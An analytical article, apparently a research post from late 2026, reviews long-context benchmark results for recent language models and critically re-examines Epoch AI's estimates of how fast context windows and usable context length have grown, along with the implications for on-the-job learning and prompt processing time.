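The older results on retrieval no longer describe the best models. In September 2026 OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest form of MRCR, in which a model must pick out one of eight matching passages. Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% on those of 512K to 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In April 2025 GPT-4.1 had done no better than chance with only two passages. Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That seems right for telling similar passages apart at up to 1 million tokens. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini.

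GraphWalks requires more reasoning. The prompt is a long list of links between points whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. In the easier version, the model must list a given point's "parents", the points that link directly to it. In the harder version, it must list every point exactly a certain number of steps from a starting point. If it misses a link on the first step, it may also miss all the points reached through that link.

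Anthropic published these scores in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5. The F1 score is out of 100, and a model loses points for both wrong and missing names.

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | Several steps, 256K | Several steps, 1M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
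| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on the easier version of GraphWalks between 256K and 1 million tokens, but nearly 12 on the harder one. Some of that loss may not come from difficulty reading long text, because, as Chroma notes, longer GraphWalks prompts contain bigger networks, which make the problem itself harder.

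The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also rough. Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI, but for its own models it changed how it scored empty answers and clarified the instructions for the harder version. Customers can't repeat the longest tests because those prompts exceed the 1-million-token limit of Anthropic's public API.

The long-context section of Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 omits GraphWalks and reports only ProgramBench. In this test, the model gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, against 86.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic argues that this test is closer to what customers do, and some runs filled the whole context window. But the score combines short and long runs and also depends on programming skill, so it can't show the length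 at which the model starts to lose track of information in its context.

AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require reasoning across several real documents, such as company reports and legal texts. In a comparison Subquadratic published in December 2026, SubQ Savant scored 84.5%, GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81.8% and Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. With only 100 questions, the differences among the first four are too small to mean much. All five models are cheaper than the flagships, so a good score no longer requires the most expensive models. But the document sets average only about 100,000 tokens each, a tenth of a flagship's window. Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, doesn't include AA-LCR.

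Anthropic's methods suggest a full window isn't always the best choice. When it gave Mythos 5 a budget of 10 million tokens for a web research test, it had the model compact its history at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. Either lower cost or better accuracy could explain this choice. In Codex, OpenAI is trying an alternative to repeated compaction, in which GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows for details missing from the notes.

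The largest gap in the evidence is on comprehension between 256K and 1 million tokens. Fiction.LiveBench stops at 192K and LongBench Pro at 256K, so neither covers the last three quarters of a flagship model's 1-million-token window. MRCR and GraphWalks reach 1 million tokens, but they use artificial text. A model that can find the third of eight poems in a million tokens may still misjudge how the evidence in court records of that length fits together.

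The RULER scores for Savant and Fern are the main evidence of how well models use contexts beyond 1 million tokens. Savant also scored 68% on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test with texts from 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts scored about 54% with 15 minutes per question. But most of the texts are under 128,000 words, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well Savant handles the longest ones. Mirendil has promised fuller long-context results for Fern, according to 杨.

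## How fast have context windows grown?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. That is a fair summary of those two years, but the growth did not continue at that rate. The longest advertised window was 10 million tokens in April 2025 and, with one possible exception, is still 10 million in December 2026.

### How Epoch AI got 30 times a year

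Epoch AI took the window sizes of 123 models from Artificial Analysis and the release dates from its own database. It kept each model whose window was among the ten longest on the day it came out, which left 38 models released between May 2023 and April 2025. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length:

log₁₀(window) = a + b × (years since the start)

On a logarithmic scale, equal steps upward represent equal multiples, so a straight line with slope *b* means that context windows grow by a constant factor of 10 to the power *b* each year. A slope of about 1.48 gives a factor of 30. The fit has an R² of 0.76, so release date accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the logarithm of context window length.

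Epoch AI tested how much its estimate depended on the particular models in the sample by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 10 to 50 times a year. This range accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models, but not for any change in the trend after the data end.

### One jump does most of the work

So few models were on the list in mid-2023 that even 4K windows ranked among the ten longest. This low starting point should make the trend line steeper.

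A least-squares line through the 38 models gives growth by a factor of about 26 a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. The estimate is still about 26 without the nine models released before Claude 2.1 in November 2023.

The jump to million-token windows matters much more. Google's Gemini 1.5 models enter the data on 23 and 24 May 2024 with windows of 1 and 2 million tokens. A line through the models before 23 May rises about 14-fold a year, while a line through the models from that day on rises only about 3-fold, or 1.3-fold without Llama 4 Scout. The line through the whole period is steeper than either because it also includes the jump between them. So growth had slowed sharply by the time Epoch AI published its estimate, but including Llama 4 Scout, with its 10-million-token window, made much of the slowdown hard to see.

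Simple comparisons between two models give an even wider spread of rates:

| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-1, 512 tokens, June 2018 | GPT-3.5, 4,096, late 2022 | 8× | 1.6× |
| GPT-3.5, 4,096, late 2022 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1M, February 2024 | 244× | 80–90× |
| GPT-1, 512, June 2018 | Llama 4 Scout, 10M, April 2025 | 19,500× | 4.3× |
| Claude, 100K, May 2023 | Llama 4 Scout, 10M, April 2025 | 100× | 11× |
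| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1M, February 2024 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.05M, November 2026 | 1.05× | 1.02× |

All five rates are correct for their endpoints. The most useful single figure for the whole record is probably growth by a factor of 4 to 5 per year up to April 2025, though windows never grew at that pace for long.

An earlier attempt at a rule, Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*, used only OpenAI's models. Rickard wrote that their context windows had doubled every year on average for five years, then proposed a law under which they would double every two years. Yet his figures, 512 tokens in 2018 and 128,000 in 2023, show that they roughly tripled each year. Of these three rates, yearly doubling has held up best. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens in November 2023, it gives 1.02 million in November 2026, almost exactly what GPT-6.2 Astra has. The match is partly luck, since OpenAI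 first reached 1 million in April 2025 and later went back down to 400,000.

### What the trend implied for 2026

If context windows had kept growing 30-fold a year from Scout's 10 million tokens, the longest would now be about 3 billion tokens. At 10-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would be about 470 million. Scout's window was unusually long for its date, so the fitted line, which had reached about 3.5 million tokens by April 2025, is a fairer starting point. Growth of 30-fold a year from there would still give about 1 billion tokens.

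Nothing with a confirmed window is close. Mirendil's Fern 0.1 advertises 10 million tokens, and so does Pokee-Isaac 28B, a compact model from Pokee AI. Dangel (2026), in *Introducing SubQ*, reported a research result at 12 million tokens, but the model that Subquadratic offered at the time was a 1-million-token preview. (Magic's research model had 100 million back in August 2024, so counting research models doesn't rescue the trend either.)

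The possible exception appeared on 3 December. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reports that the new model has 120 times the memory of leading AI models. If "memory" means the context window and the comparison is with a 1-million-token flagship, the new model's window would be about 120 million tokens. That would be a new record by a wide margin, but only a quarter of what tenfold annual growth would have produced.

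Predictions based on the plateau have been more accurate than the trend line. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), the journalist Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the context windows of frontier models would stay around 1 million tokens through 2026. Williams expected the computing demands of attention to hold back longer windows, which would also add little for most tasks. With less than a month left in the year, the prediction looks right. In March, AINews' *Context Drought* (2026) went further and offered to bet that windows would not grow meaningfully beyond 1 million tokens for two years. The outcome of that bet already depends on whether models from startups count.

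Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised its estimate. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute and chip performance but none for context windows. Its *Data Insights* entries from September to early December don't include one either.

### The 80% accuracy length

Epoch AI also tried to measure how fast usable length was growing. Its measure, the 80% accuracy length, is the input length at which a model's fitted accuracy falls to 80%. The measure combines Fiction.LiveBench's questions about stories with the two-passage version of MRCR.

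For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the input length at which the line crossed 80%. It discarded lengths below 50 tokens, because models with such short lengths couldn't do the task at all, and averaged the two remaining lengths.

Only 30 models had scores on both benchmarks. For another 26 with a score on just one, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the relationship between the two benchmarks among the other models. That relationship is weak (R² = 0.37), so one of the two lengths is a rough estimate for nearly half the models.

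The results have little to do with the advertised window:

| Model | Release or version date | Advertised window | 80% accuracy length |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10M | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1M | 2,434 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200K | 2,530 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200K | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 25 March 2025 | 1M | 122,505 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 9 April 2025 | 1M | 13,643 |
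| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 6 May 2025 | 1M | 25,747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 5 June 2025 | 1M | 876,930 |

o3 has a far shorter window than Scout but stayed above 80% for about 270 times as much text. Reasoning before answering seems to explain part of such gaps. Epoch AI lists several models a second time with the label "8k", which apparently means an allowance of 8,000 reasoning tokens, and the lengths for those entries are four to eight times as great. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, goes from about 18,000 tokens to 142,000.

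Using the models that ranked in the top ten at release, Epoch AI estimated that the 80% accuracy length was growing 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. It also reported a rise of over 250-fold in nine months. The best single value rose only 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025. The 250-fold figure is probably the rise along the fitted line, since growth of 3,000-fold a year comes to about 260-fold over the 8.4 months of data.

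### How fragile the measure is

The four Gemini 2.5 Pro entries are the clearest reason for caution. The March and April entries both have "03-25" in their model names, so they are probably the same model or nearly the same, yet their lengths differ ninefold. The June version's length is 34 times the May version's. Google may well have improved the model in a month, but an improvement that large is hard to believe.

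The method makes jumps like this likely. When a good model's accuracy falls slowly, its fitted line is almost flat, so a small change in the line's height greatly changes the length at which it crosses 80%. Suppose accuracy drops five points for every tenfold increase in length. If every score were three points higher, or about one more correct answer on a 36-question benchmark, the 80% accuracy length would be about four times as long.

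The top value, an average of two lengths, is also longer than much of the evidence covers. At least one of the two lengths must be 877,000 tokens or more, but Fiction.LiveBench only tests up to 192,000, and the model's context window is limited to 1 million.

The growth rate is just as unstable. A fit to the 30 top-ten entries in Epoch AI's table reproduces its figure of roughly 3,000. Removing the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro halves the rate to about 1,500, and using only the models from 2025 raises it to about 200,000. Since such small changes to the sample move the rate by a factor of more than 100, it is good evidence only that usable length was rising fast.

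Epoch AI acknowledges that the growth rate is "difficult to characterize precisely", that results past 192,000 tokens are less reliable, and that many real tasks are probably harder than these two benchmarks. It chose the two-passage version of MRCR because more models had scores on it and the scores were more spread out. On the eight-passage version, even the June Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 80% only at 8K tokens. The same model's usable length was therefore either 877,000 tokens or less than 16,000, depending on the test.

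That harder version allows a rough update. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on it at 512K to 1 million tokens in September 2026, so the length at which the best models stay above 80% grew at least 30-fold in 15 months. The two scores come from different testers and cover only retrieval from artificial conversations, but the gap is far too large for those limitations to explain. Usable length on this task kept growing quickly while flagship windows stayed the same size. That growth can't continue for long unless windows get longer, because usable length can't exceed the window.

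### Very long contexts as a way to learn on the job

In an essay published around September 2025, Epoch AI asked what would follow if context windows kept growing, even at a fraction of the rate of 30 times a year. Its main answer was that models might learn on the job. Current models have no memory between requests, so they can't build up experience the way a new employee does. With a long enough window, a model could keep a record of all its past work in context, including its mistakes and how it fixed them.

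A window of 1 million tokens holds very little experience if the record is a video of a computer screen. Epoch AI assumed 250 tokens per image and two images per second:

1,000,000 ÷ (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour

Ten million tokens would hold about six hours of recording, and 10 billion would hold nearly eight months. Because that recording runs day and night, it covers as many hours as almost three years of full-time work.

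Text is far more compact. Epoch AI estimated that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens in a working day, or about 35 million in a year. At that rate, a flagship model's window already holds ten days of a person's reading and thinking, and a 10-million-token window holds more than three months. If text is enough, the main obstacle today is how well models use the window.

The strongest objection is that much of what people learn at work is tacit, so a written record would leave it out. Epoch AI partly accepts this and suggests that a model could spend idle time reorganising its notes and connecting new information to old, or that developers could train a key-value cache to store the knowledge more densely than text does. Neither would help unless employers also recorded much more of their work in a form a model can read.

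A model may also not stay sensible over such a long history. Epoch AI points to Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending machine business. Some lost large sums through strange decisions well before their windows were full. Epoch AI suggests more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts long tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Longer windows would allow longer attempts, but research would slow down, because a developer who trains on month-long tasks may wait a month to find out whether an idea works.

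How soon context windows grow from 10 million tokens to 10 billion depends almost entirely on the growth rate. It would take two years at 30 times a year, three years at 10 times, and nearly five at the long-run rate of 4.3 times. Twenty months after Scout's release, the windows on offer have grown little or not at all beyond 10 million tokens.

Reading time may be a more serious barrier than the essay acknowledged. In 2026 Epoch AI measured how long models took to begin answering prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5's wait grew almost in proportion to the prompt's length, while each extra token added more to GPT-5.6 Sol's wait than the one before. Extending the fitted curves to 10 million tokens, which Epoch AI calls a stress test rather than a forecast, gives waits of about 2 minutes for Sonnet 5 and 19 minutes for Sol.

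At 10 billion tokens, a thousand times as long, the same curves give waits of 36 hours and 33 years. These figures are extrapolations, and OpenAI has already reduced the curvature by 59% from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a 59% cut would still leave a wait of more than a decade. Epoch AI thinks that if the time to process a prompt keeps growing with the square of its length, agents may do better to store their history outside the window and compact it aggressively.
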